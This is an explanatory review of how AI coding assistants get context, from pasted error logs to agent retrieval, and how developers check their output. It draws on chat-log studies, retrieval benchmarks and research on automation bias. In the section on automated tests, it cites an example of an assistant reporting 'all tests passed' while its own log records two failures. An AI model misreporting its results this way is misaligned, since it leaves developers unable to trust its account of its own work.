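# User-supplied context and the checking of AI coding assistants' output

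## How a coding assistant gets its context, and how its output is checked

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or changes program code on request. Coding assistants range from autocomplete, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, to coding agents, which search a project's files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The context is all the input the underlying model has when it answers, such as instructions, files, error logs and earlier messages. The assistant may fetch some of this itself, which is called retrieval, and the user may paste, attach or state the rest. The user then decides how closely to check the code the assistant produces.

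A hypothetical example shows how context and checking are connected. A small firm's program for e-mailing customers with overdue invoices crashes. A developer pastes the error log into a chat window, along with the one file named in the log, `reminders.py`, and asks for a fix. The log shows that the program tried to compare today's date with an empty value, so the assistant adds a line that skips any invoice without a due date. The developer runs the new version, and it finishes without an error. But the due dates are missing because a different file, `import.py`, which nobody opened, has been discarding them since the bank changed its date format. The program now sends no reminders for invoices imported since that change.

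The edit was sensible given a log and one file, but the context lacked the file that mattered. Verification, meaning any test of whether output is right, consisted of a single run, which could not show that reminders were missing.

### What the assistant can see

In that exchange, the developer did the retrieval by choosing which file to copy, and early assistants left little alternative. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, sort the tools by where the work is executed. Their first generation includes GitHub Copilot, previewed in June 2021, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022. These tools propose text that the developer has to read, adapt, insert and run. As late as mid-2023, according to the paper, none of the common assistants could open a second file or read an error message unprompted.

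Assistants built into code editors could draw context from more of the project. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes how Cursor, an AI code editor, added chat and context from the wider codebase to the inline suggestions that Copilot had made familiar. Such an assistant can use the files open in the editor and, if it indexes the project, passages from closed files. `import.py` might then have entered the context even if the developer hadn't thought of it, provided that the index search ranked it high enough.

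A coding agent can search for context itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines one as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, that works towards a given goal. The model requests an action, such as a search for every line that mentions due dates. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to choose its next step. Depending on the settings, the software may first ask the user to approve a command or an edit. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of mass-market agents to between November 2024 and May 2025, when Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all gained or launched such a mode. They report that on SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real bug reports and the repositories they concern, the best model of late 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of tasks; by May 2025 the figure on a human-validated set was above 70 percent. The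 productivity studies they review all examined older, non-agentic tools, as did much of the older research on checking.

Search still reaches only what is in the files. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports from interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents that these systems retrieve what someone wrote down but miss what developers tell one another. Nothing marks the missing information, either. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a case in which an agent did not know about an undocumented agreement between two components and submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

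An assistant also has only partial access to the user's intent. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes a change as correct relative to an intent, and much of a project's intent is in neither its tests nor its code. Even if an agent had found the fault in `import.py`, it would still need the firm to decide whether the reminder program should skip an invoice that really has no due date, stop, or pass the invoice to a person.

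*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through eight database incidents in a message-dispatch system at a large technology company. The agent could read the whole repository and run the tests, but it could not query the live database itself. It wrote the queries, and a person ran them and returned the results, by which time a short-lived lock might have vanished. Five of the incidents depended on many processes running at once. In all five, the agent began with a wrong diagnosis or fix and lacked access to some of the evidence it needed, although a reasoning error also contributed in four of them. In the other three incidents, the agent already had everything it needed.

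In one of the five, two parts of the program conflicted over the same database row. The agent's first fix saved the row sooner, but the production logs then recorded 12 more failures in six minutes, and only a third change worked. Pinto judged the wrong guesses to be consistent with everything the agent had seen up to then, and the same is true of the edit to `reminders.py`. This account comes from one engineer, who directed the agent during the incidents, and it includes no comparison run in which the agent had wider access. An open-weights model from DeepSeek served about 79 percent of the calls, so it is unclear how far a stronger model would have got with the same evidence.

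### Ways of checking, and what each can miss

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives a rough picture of how researchers check the code they get back. In a survey conducted in July and August 2025, researchers who program each described one task they had done with an AI tool and how they judged the result. Of the 506 who gave usable accounts, 52.8 percent mentioned running the code, 22.5 percent inspecting its output and 19.4 percent reading the code. Using a test suite and asking the tool to explain itself were each mentioned by 2.8 percent. These are recollections, mostly from people at American universities, and about 62 percent of respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool, so we can learn little from the figures about people who work with agents.

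O'Brien and colleagues used "running the code" to mean starting it by hand and checking that it finishes without errors. This catches crashes, but it missed the lost reminders because losing them raises no error. Looking at the output catches more problems, but only for someone who knows what the output should be, and scientists who write code to explore data often do not.

Reading the diff, the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, can reveal a wrong condition or a deleted safeguard that the tests never exercise. But the diff shows little beyond the change itself. In the invoice case, it contains one new line in `reminders.py`, nothing from `import.py`, and nothing about the options the assistant passed over. *Lore* (2026) describes the same problem in the saved history of software projects, which preserves each final diff but loses the constraints and rejected alternatives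 behind it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewers can also overestimate their own understanding. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first or the attempt fails, whereas reviewers can approve a change they only believe they understand, and nothing in the process exposes the mistake. Spinellis bases this argument on general psychology, without measurements of code review.

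Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They are easy to repeat and good at catching broken behaviour that somebody thought to test. If the firm's tests use invoices with due dates typed in by hand, they all pass. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees raised a related worry, that existing tests become the standard because they exist, even where they are incomplete or out of date, and that a better solution can then fail them. Who reads the results also matters. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports "all tests passed" while its own execution log records two failures.

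Comparing the output with the requirement would have exposed the invoice fault. Every overdue customer should get a reminder, so the developer could have counted the overdue invoices in the ledger and the e-mails, and found that the numbers differed. This check works even when nobody knows which file caused the fault, but it takes longer than a test run and covers only stated requirements.

A user can easily ask the assistant whether its work is right, but the answer comes from the same model and, unless the assistant looks further, from the same context. *Between the Commits* (2026) found error rates of about 10 percent in coding sessions, both for assistants' diagnoses of root causes and for their explanations of how something works. It also found at least one inaccuracy in 22 to 23 percent of responses. AI models did the scoring, and their verdicts matched human ones in 93 to 98 percent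 of cases, depending on the type of statement. A different model can provide a second opinion. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested such reviews on errors planted in code and analyses, and even the combined reviews identified only 56.7 percent of those errors, as counted by an automated matcher.

### Scrutiny, error detection and overreliance

Scrutiny is the attention and effort that go into checking output, and error detection is the share of the errors present that a person finds. A developer could study the one-line diff in `reminders.py` for half an hour and find nothing wrong, while a colleague who spent five minutes counting e-mails would find the fault. The developer would have given the output more scrutiny, but the colleague would have done better at error detection. Studies often measure one and draw conclusions about the other.

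*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, in which 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But some of those who checked a claim did so with the same chatbot that had supplied it, and participants agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner specifically when its information was wrong. Counting clicks on the fact-checking tools would not have revealed either of these problems.

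A third matter is overreliance, which here means accepting wrong output that a worthwhile check would have caught. Not every check is worthwhile, because checking takes time and much of what people check turns out to be fine. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) observes that nobody can judge whether people overrely on a system without first saying how much checking would have been optimal.

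### When a check pays

Some simple arithmetic makes that judgment explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that a given check finds the error if it is there, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check, with *L* and *c* in the same unit. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the user pays *c* and still bears the errors that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is the cheaper course when

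*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 60 percent of errors, and that a missed error takes 100 minutes to repair later. If one output in five is wrong, checking saves an average of 12 minutes of repair per output (0.20 × 0.6 × 100), which is more than the check takes, but the saving falls to 3 minutes (0.05 × 0.6 × 100) if only one in twenty is wrong. The break-even error rate is *p* = 10/60, or about one output in six. If the repair takes 1,000 minutes, the break-even rate drops to about one in sixty, which is why the same person may sensibly skim a throwaway script and read every line of a payment routine.

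So checking less is not in itself overreliance. If assistants make fewer errors, *p* falls, and a user who checks less than before may be right to. Some definitions of overreliance don't allow for this. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) usefully distinguishes between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and using the AI but verifying its answer with extra effort. But its working measure of collective overreliance is a population's drift from verifying to accepting, which the arithmetic above shows is sometimes correct. The opposite mistake is to treat checking as waste. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes dividing what a team spends on automated builds and tests, review, security checks and rework by what it spends on generating the code. It warns against simply lowering this ratio, since a team can do that by skipping tests, and suggests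 making checking cheaper at a fixed level of reliability.

The formula omits false alarms and the value of what a reader learns about the code while checking it. It also assumes that one person bears both *c* and *L*. A developer who saves ten minutes on a review may be passing the loss to a colleague or a customer, so a choice that benefits the developer can be bad overall. Users also don't know *p* and have to guess it from experience with the tool or from how the output looks.

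How often people accept an AI's wrong answers depends partly on how much effort checking takes, at least in the laboratory. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time in the main design. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often in a maze of 25 by 25 squares than in one of 10 by 10, where checking was easy. Highlighting the AI's proposed route made no clear difference in those two sizes, but it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50, where tracing the route spared people a long search. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced acceptance of wrong answers further, and so did higher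 pay for correct answers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to code. First, Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, even when checking it would not have been worth the effort. Second, a reviewer can check a maze answer almost completely by seeing whether the highlighted route crosses a wall, but can't check code as conclusively by reading a diff.

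### Automation bias

People can also consistently misjudge the sum in one direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Earlier research divides the resulting errors into two types. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a system's wrong advice. In Spinellis's versions for code, a reviewer fails to notice that the assistant left out an error handler, or accepts a routine that duplicates an existing one.

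The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training or instructions do not prevent it. Attention played a central part, and the related habit of complacency, monitoring a system too little, appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. A developer who does something else while an agent works is in roughly the same position. That evidence predates language models by more than a decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

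Automation bias can enter the formula in two places. A developer who assumes that the assistant would have mentioned any problem uses too low a *p*. One who reads the diff inattentively makes *d* much smaller while barely reducing *c*. Someone who rarely checks may be making either mistake, or may have reasonably judged that the check was not worth making, and how often a person checks is not enough to tell these cases apart.

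## What developers supply in 11,579 logged chat sessions, and why

In the invoice example, the assistant had only the log and the file that the developer chose to paste. Logged conversations show how often developers supply such material. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 11,579 chat sessions for *Programming by Chat*, which 899 developers held with Cursor and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. These sessions took place inside code editors, where the assistant could draw on the project's files. The developers used SpecStory, a tool that saves each chat as a text file in the project folder, and had uploaded those files with their code to 1,300 public repositories on GitHub. No researcher set the tasks or watched the work.

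### How the researchers labelled the messages

Tang and colleagues analysed only the 74,998 messages that developers wrote. They classified each message by what the developer was doing, such as requesting code, reporting a failure or supplying a fact. Three researchers coded 300 messages together and then revised the categories over three more rounds, the last of which changed nothing. The final scheme had 20 labels in seven groups. About 30 percent of messages had more than one label. For example, "@config.yaml — set up the database connection" points the assistant to a file and also asks for code.

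GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled the whole collection. For each message, it also received the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply. To check the labels, two researchers independently coded 400 messages, 20 for each label, and settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement before discussion was 0.669 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the purpose of a message is not always obvious even to people.

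Measured against the settled labels, the model's macro-averaged F1 score was 0.802. F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's uses of a label that were right, and recall, *R*, is the share of the true cases that it found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A macro-averaged score is the mean of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Average precision was 0.774 and average recall was 0.851. A classifier with exactly those values would apply a label about 10 percent too often, since the ratio of labels applied to true cases is recall divided by precision. Accuracy differs from label to label, so this is only a rough guide to how far off the shares below may be.

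### What the messages contain

Five kinds of message relate to context and checking. The wording of the examples comes from the chat logs, except in the pasted-log example, which uses the invoice program as an illustration.

| Label | What the developer does | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom description | Describes a malfunction in words | 14.77% | "table doesn't update until I refresh" |
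| Pasted log | Copies in machine-generated errors or traces | 8.84% | The crash log from the invoice program |
| Information injection | Supplies facts or resources to work from | 8.46% | "see the attached openapi.yaml" |
| Behaviour specification | Sets limits on what the assistant may do, or how independently | 6.14% | "only analyze; do not modify the code" |
| Validation | Asks the assistant to review code or inspect a result | 3.99% | "Is the current implementation correct in this form?" |

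We can't simply add the shares for pasted logs and injected information, because one message may contain both. The share of messages with at least one of the two is

8.84 + 8.46 − (share with both)

The share of messages with a pasted log, injected information or both would be 17.30 percent if no message had both labels, and 8.84 percent if every message with injected information also had a pasted log. In the same study, 39.74 percent of the messages with a pasted log had a second label of any kind, which is 3.51 percent of all messages. At most that many messages could have had both a log and injected information, so the combined share is at least 13.79 percent. Roughly one message in six or seven therefore contained a pasted log or injected information, subject to the classifier's errors.

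Pasted logs and injected information differ in size and timing. The median message with a pasted log was 718 characters long, and the median message with injected information was 162. Developers injected information more often at the start of a session, in 11.82 percent of opening messages against 7.84 percent of later ones. They tended to paste logs in the middle of debugging. Among the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, Tang and colleagues identified a group of 968 that centered on failures, and a quarter of the messages in that group contained a log. The groups overlap a good deal, and the researchers treat them as typical patterns rather than separate classes. Developers sometimes pasted one log after another, in one case in 13 consecutive messages. They were carrying results from the program to the assistant, much as the engineer in Pinto's database incidents carried query results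 to Claude Code.

Symptom descriptions, the most common of the five, are context too, but the user has to put them into words. Tang and colleagues observed that developers rarely said what in the code might be causing a problem. They described what they saw, often in a few words such as "still stuck", and left the diagnosis to the assistant. The researchers see these short messages as a way to find out whether the assistant can solve the problem without a fuller explanation, which the developer can add later if needed. A third of all messages were 50 characters or shorter. So the typical developer in these logs doesn't provide everything that might be relevant.

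Validation requests show how often developers asked the assistant to check something, but not how often they checked it themselves. If a developer read every changed line and ran the program, the chat would not record it, and the exports do not consistently record whether a user accepted or rejected an edit. In some requests, the developer asked the assistant both to run a command and to interpret the result. Tang and colleagues worry that an assistant that diagnoses the fault, explains the code and validates the fix may become the only check on its own work.

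### Whose habits these are

Most of the projects were small and new. Of the repositories, 67.3 percent had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits, or saved changes, over four active days. The developers had chosen to install SpecStory and publish their chats, so Tang and colleagues describe them as closer to early adopters and heavy users than to developers in general. Commercial teams may supply different things, because colleagues of the person typing hold much of the knowledge about a program.

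The researchers also left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, mostly Claude Code. Those logs mix users' messages with tool output, and users of such agents tend to hand over a whole task rather than discuss each step. The shares may not apply to these sessions. For instance, an agent that runs the tests itself already has the error messages, so its user would have less reason to paste them.

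Tang and colleagues probably undercounted injected information in the sessions they studied, because SpecStory does not reliably save images, other attachments or references to code inserted through the editor. The study also gives one set of shares for the whole 18 months, during which Cursor and Copilot both gained agent modes. Pasting a log may have been the only way to show the assistant an error in September 2024, but by early 2026 the assistant may have been able to get the same log itself by running one command.

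In Tang and colleagues' data, developers told the assistant to run a command or use another tool in the development environment in 10.50 percent of messages. This suggests that the assistant could sometimes have fetched what the developer supplied, for example by reproducing an error itself, though not necessarily in the sessions where someone pasted one. The study did not test this.

### Material the assistant cannot reach

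The logs record what developers typed but not why, so the reasons have to come from other evidence. The best-documented reason is that the assistant has no other way to get the material. A chatbot in a browser used to depend on the developer for almost all information about a project.

Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025), in *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, examined 433 conversations with the browser version of ChatGPT that developers had linked in GitHub issues, which are public threads about a bug or a requested feature. The chats used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both far weaker than current models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They still show how often people left out necessary material that ChatGPT had no other way to get.

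The researchers looked for four kinds of gap in the developers' prompts: missing context, missing technical specifications, unclear instructions, and several problems mixed in one conversation. They counted context as missing if a prompt lacked essentials such as the developer's aim, earlier attempts, the code, the error log or facts about the project. At least one gap appeared in 44.6 percent of the 749 prompts in issues that were still open, compared with 12.6 percent of the 849 in closed issues. Missing context was the most common gap in both groups, affecting 262 prompts in open issues (35 percent) and 77 in closed ones (9 percent).

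One developer wanted a Python library to cope with the computer being suspended, but did not explain what the library did or what framework it used. ChatGPT's answer relied on functions that did not exist. Another developer wanted to merge rows from different database tables and got an unsatisfactory answer, then pasted in the structure of a table and got working code on the next attempt. Developers supplied missing context more often in closed issues, where 25 of the 56 conversations with missing context ended with no gaps, compared with 17 of 89 in open issues.

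Ehsani and colleagues assumed that a chat had helped if its issue was closed and had not helped if it was open. This is a weak measure of success, since someone may close an issue after solving it another way, or leave it open because nobody has had time to apply a good answer. Difficult problems are also harder to describe fully, so difficulty could explain both the gaps and the open issues. When the researchers rechecked 50 conversations with the issue's status hidden, they found additional gaps in only four, so knowing the outcome probably did not distort the labelling much.

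They also tried to predict whether an issue was closed from measurable features of the prompts, such as spelling mistakes and the number and length of code snippets. The best model was right 62 percent of the time. Guessing "closed" every time would have been right 60.5 percent of the time, because 262 of the 433 conversations belonged to closed issues. The number of error messages had almost no weight in the model. The study is good evidence that users omitted context the chatbot needed, but it doesn't show how much pasting another log would have improved the answer.

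Assistants inside an editor can access far more, but not everything. One developer in Tang and colleagues' logs told the assistant about restarting the editor to make a changed environment variable take effect. The restart happened outside the conversation and left no trace in the code. In a case like this, the user has to supply the context because the assistant can't get it anywhere else.

### Material the assistant has missed or lost before

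Sometimes the assistant does not use a file it could reach, or acts as if it lacks a fact it had earlier in the conversation. A user who has seen this may paste the material in next time. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) document these failures in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*. Lyu also led the interviews with agent builders described earlier. For this paper, the team sampled 361 user reviews of 32 AI extensions for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. They had collected the list of extensions in November 2024.

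They separated two abilities that users often lump together. The first is understanding the relevant code and instructions once the assistant has them. The second, which they call context awareness, is finding the relevant material and retaining it. Of the reviews that mentioned the first ability, 73 percent were positive. Of the mentions of context awareness, 38 percent were positive and 57 percent were negative. One user complained that an assistant did not see class definitions in files that weren't open, and another wrote that an assistant forgot the context by the next question.

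These percentages rest on only 21 mentions. The mentions suggest that users were more consistently annoyed when a tool lost context than when it failed to find it. Six of the seven comments on memory were negative, while comments on awareness of the wider project were almost evenly split, with seven positive and six negative. Five of the 32 extensions offered only line-by-line completion, so a user might have been criticising a tool never designed to search the project.

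Lyu and colleagues document the complaints in their review study, but they did not track whether the reviewers started supplying more context as a result, so that link is a plausible inference. One reviewer praised a tool both for indexing the repository and for letting users add context by hand with the @ sign, so at least some users value manual selection even when automatic retrieval is available.

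In Tang and colleagues' logs, a message reporting a failed fix was 5.19 times as likely as usual to follow another such message within a session, but only 1.19 times as likely across the break between sessions. Every kind of request was still more likely than usual to continue into the next session. The researchers took this to mean that developers often opened a new chat to clear accumulated context while continuing the same task.

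Starting a new chat discards the confusion of the old one, but also its useful context. Some developers therefore asked the assistant to write a file recording progress, or a prompt for the next chat. The user then doesn't have to write the context, and later only has to point the new session to the file. The need to carry information across sessions is documented, but the proportion of all pasted material that serves this purpose is unknown.

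### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Retrieval also fails when no file contains the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected remarks on this from developers working on large projects they knew well, in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One said that an assistant behaved like a new contributor and did not pick the right place for an edit. Another said that the developers knew what data the program would handle, but the model lacked the information that one particular line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility.

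An assistant can tell from the code what that line does, but the line may look useless if nobody recorded which old data still depend on it. Developers can explain this only if they remember it at the right moment and realise that the assistant doesn't know. The same participant called such knowledge very hard to provide as context. Becker and colleagues note that they often asked developers probing questions, which may have influenced the answers. The remarks also concern models from early 2025. Better models can infer more from code, but they still don't have access to reasons that exist only in someone's memory.

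In 2026, people who build coding agents described the same difficulty. One told Lyu and colleagues that he had to ask a developer why a piece of code was written the way it was, and that "the model has no way to ask". The missing context included the reasons for a design, constraints from the project's past, and conventions that everyone on the team simply knew. The interviewees did not think that loading more of the repository would help, and some warned that it could hide what mattered.

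They suggested several remedies, which 80 other agent builders then rated. Recording recurring pitfalls and conventions as reusable instructions was rated as effective by 83.8 percent. Having the agent pause when it lacked essential knowledge, so that a developer could find the right person and pass on the answer, was approved by 83.5 percent. Another 73.1 percent supported starting with a little context and adding more only when the task requires it. These ratings are professional agent builders' opinions about usefulness, not measured effects.

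Both groups of practitioners report that assistants lack undocumented knowledge, but neither study counts how often users supply it. The METR remarks suggest that users will often supply too little, because experienced developers no longer notice that they have the knowledge most worth stating. The need to supply undocumented knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for why people paste in whole files that the assistant could open, especially since the contents of those files are already written down.

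### Steering, limiting and saving effort

Users also supply context to control what the assistant does with the material it already has. Tang and colleagues found such instructions in 6.14 percent of the messages they labelled. One developer told the assistant to stop and ask if it encountered an error. Others told it "you decide". An assistant cannot learn by searching which of these a user wants on a particular day.

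Naming a file can also steer the assistant. A developer who writes "see the attached openapi.yaml", a file that describes a program's interface, supplies the file's contents and also indicates that they are relevant. The assistant may have been able to open the file without knowing that it should follow this one rather than an older description elsewhere in the project. Some agent builders select material for a similar reason. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that his team kept the context as small as possible to avoid confusing the agent.

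Speed is also a likely motive, but the evidence for it is less direct. *From Requirements to Code* (2025), a study of professional developers who use language models, found that participants tried to reduce the work of adding context by using prompt templates, reusing material from earlier chats, or filling in background information in advance. For simple tasks such as routine code, they skipped most of this preparation. One participant's rule was to state anything that was "not so obvious" and could affect the answer.

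These practices show people saving themselves effort. They may also paste logs to save the assistant a search, but that is a further inference. It makes sense in many situations, because an error is often already on the screen and copying it takes seconds. To reproduce the error, the assistant may need to install software, start a server and repeat the steps that led to the crash. Pasting the log could then be faster, even though the assistant could have produced it. Tang and colleagues did not record how long either route took.

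### Habit carried over from browser chat

A developer who got used to copying files and errors into ChatGPT may keep doing so in an editor or with an agent that can look things up. This is an inference, because none of the studies above followed individual developers from one kind of tool to the other or asked them whether they pasted out of habit.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. In METR's trial, 93 percent of the 16 participants had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, so many of them had started in the browser. *From Requirements to Code* describes the reuse of templates and old chats, which could also help a habit persist, since developers can easily keep using a template written for one tool after the limitation it addressed is gone. Tang and colleagues found that conversations in editors were mostly short and focused on handing over tasks,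 as earlier researchers had found for browser chats.

Each of these facts has other explanations. Conversations may be short because the tasks are small, and a template may stay in use because it still works. The many brief messages in the editor logs also count against the idea that developers routinely carry over a habit of supplying everything. If habit mattered a lot, we would expect people with long experience of browser chat to paste more than newcomers doing the same task with the same assistant, and the difference to shrink with practice. That comparison would have to account for experienced users knowing better what an assistant is likely to miss.

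### How much of it is redundant

If habit explains much of the pasting, a lot of what users supply should be redundant, meaning that the assistant would have found and used it anyway. A literature search found no study that measures this directly. The nearest evidence is about context files, which give agents standing instructions for a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that context files written by a language model mostly repeat existing documentation, while those written by developers add information. That comparison does not cover what people paste into a chat.

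Three messages in Tang and colleagues' logs, all counted as information injection, show why redundancy is hard to judge from the text alone. The developer who had restarted the editor was almost certainly supplying something new. Another reported adding two states to `index.d.ts`, which the assistant could have discovered by reading the file, but only if it had a reason to read it again. The attached `openapi.yaml` may have been a copy of a file in the project or may have come from somewhere else.

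To measure redundancy, a researcher would have to reconstruct the project as it was when the user sent the message, remove the supplied material from the message, and run the same assistant several times, because its searches can vary. If the assistant found the material each time and produced equally good code, the user's contribution was redundant for the result, though it may still have saved time. If the assistant never looked for the material, the user needed to supply it even though the assistant could have found it.

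## Tests of whether assistants find, or ask for, what they need

Retrieval benchmarks closely resemble the missing experiment on redundant context. Researchers give an agent a task with no pasted files, record which code it finds, and compare that with the code it needed.

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) does this for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Each task is a real issue, such as a bug report, with a known fix. The researchers took the tasks from four existing benchmarks and favoured difficult ones that few agents had solved or that needed edits in several scattered places. For each task, experienced developers marked the "gold" context, the code that someone has to read to write the fix. They started from the known fix and followed its connections through the repository, for example to the functions it calls. This took about 40 minutes per task, and the average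 gold context is about 460 lines in four files.

To check a gold context, the researchers gave it to GPT-5 without the rest of the repository and let the model attempt the fix five times. If at least one attempt passed the project's tests, another annotator removed anything superfluous from the context. If all five failed, up to two more annotators tried in turn and the three agreed on a version, so a gold context could enter the benchmark without ever passing the check. An issue can have more than one correct fix, but this seems to matter little. For 82 tasks with two equivalent fixes, the two gold contexts overlapped by 95 percent on average.

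### Recall, precision and F1

The test software logs each passage of code that the agent opens. Before submitting its fix, the agent also has to list the files and line numbers it relied on, and the main scores use this final list. If *G* is the set of gold lines and *A* is the set of lines on the agent's list, then

recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|

where |*A* ∩ *G*| is the number of lines in both sets. F1 combines the two by the same formula as for the labels in Tang and colleagues' chat study. Suppose the gold context has 200 lines and the agent lists 600, of which 150 are gold. Recall is 150/200 = 0.75, precision is 150/600 = 0.25, and F1 is 0.375. The agent has most of what it needs, mixed in with three times as much other code. Some of that other code may still be useful, since the annotators kept the gold context as short as they could.

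The team tested four models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that runs ordinary shell commands, and then ran GPT-5 in four agents with more elaborate designs. The table gives line-level averages over a subset of 500 tasks.

| Agent | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.344 | 53.0% |
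| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.311 | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 40.2% |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.376 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 51.2% |

The F1 column averages the F1 scores of individual tasks, so its values are lower than the F1 calculated from average recall and average precision. Only Agentless's F1 exactly matches that calculation, so it may have been calculated differently from the others, and its lead in the column is doubtful.

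Agents found the right files more reliably than the right lines. With GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, 71 percent of the listed files were gold, but only 30 percent of the listed lines were. The list also left out about a third of the gold files, which is a serious omission if a missing file is the equivalent of `import.py`.

The researchers conclude that elaborate search methods add little, because the four complex agents mostly scored no better than the simple one. That holds for retrieval, but Prometheus resolved 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent with the same model, despite lower recall and precision. Across the four models, the two with the highest recall also resolved the most tasks. Retrieval scores therefore help predict whether a fix will work, but not reliably.

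All four models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so current assistants probably find more than the table shows. The five agents are open source, and the team did not test products such as Cursor or Claude Code. Public benchmark tasks can also leak into training data. Devstral 2 sometimes wrote an entire solution before receiving any output from the repository, and the researchers suspect it had memorised some of the material.

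### Relevant code that agents opened and then left out

The log of opened passages allows a further comparison. If *S* is the set of all lines the agent opened, the share of gold lines that it saw but left off its final list is

drop = 1 − |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*S* ∩ *G*|

If the agent in the example had opened 190 of the 200 gold lines and listed 150, the drop would be 1 − 150/190, or 21 percent. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports drops of 18 percent for GPT-5, 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 43 percent for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2.

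The researchers interpret this as a failure to carry relevant code into the final patch. The evidence doesn't quite show this, because the list is the agent's own account of what it used and may omit lines that influenced the fix.

One of the team's case studies shows the problem in the code of the web framework Django, which ignored a time zone setting when a project used several databases. OpenHands searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code, which led it to that code. A directory listing had shown it the parallel folders for SQLite and Oracle, but it opened neither. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but repaired only the MySQL code. A developer who pastes only the file named in an error log can narrow an assistant's attention in much the same way.

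### Finding files from a test, a review comment or an error

An issue report is only one possible starting point. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, built 345 search problems from other records of development work in 25 repositories. There are four tasks:

- **code2test:** given a description of a change, find the tests that relate to it.
- **comment2context:** given a reviewer's comment and the file it concerns, find the other files needed to act on it.
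- **trace2code:** given the output of a failing test, find the source file that causes the failure.
- **edit2ripple:** given one edit, find the other files it affects.

A search tool ranks the files in the repository, and Recall@*k* is the share of relevant files that appear among the first *k*. If a problem has two relevant files and one is in the top 20, Recall@20 is 0.5. The best tool overall was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares the meaning of the query with the meaning of the code. Its Recall@5 was 0.357 and its Recall@20 was 0.703. BM25, a standard method that matches words, scored 0.190 and 0.445.

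On trace2code, which most resembles pasting a log, RepoMap scored highest, with a Recall@20 of 0.837. RepoMap uses names and references to work out how files are connected. This helps because error output often names the test that failed, while the fault lies in a file with a different name and vocabulary. Merging RepoMap's ranking with Qwen3-Embedding-8B's raised the score to 0.880.

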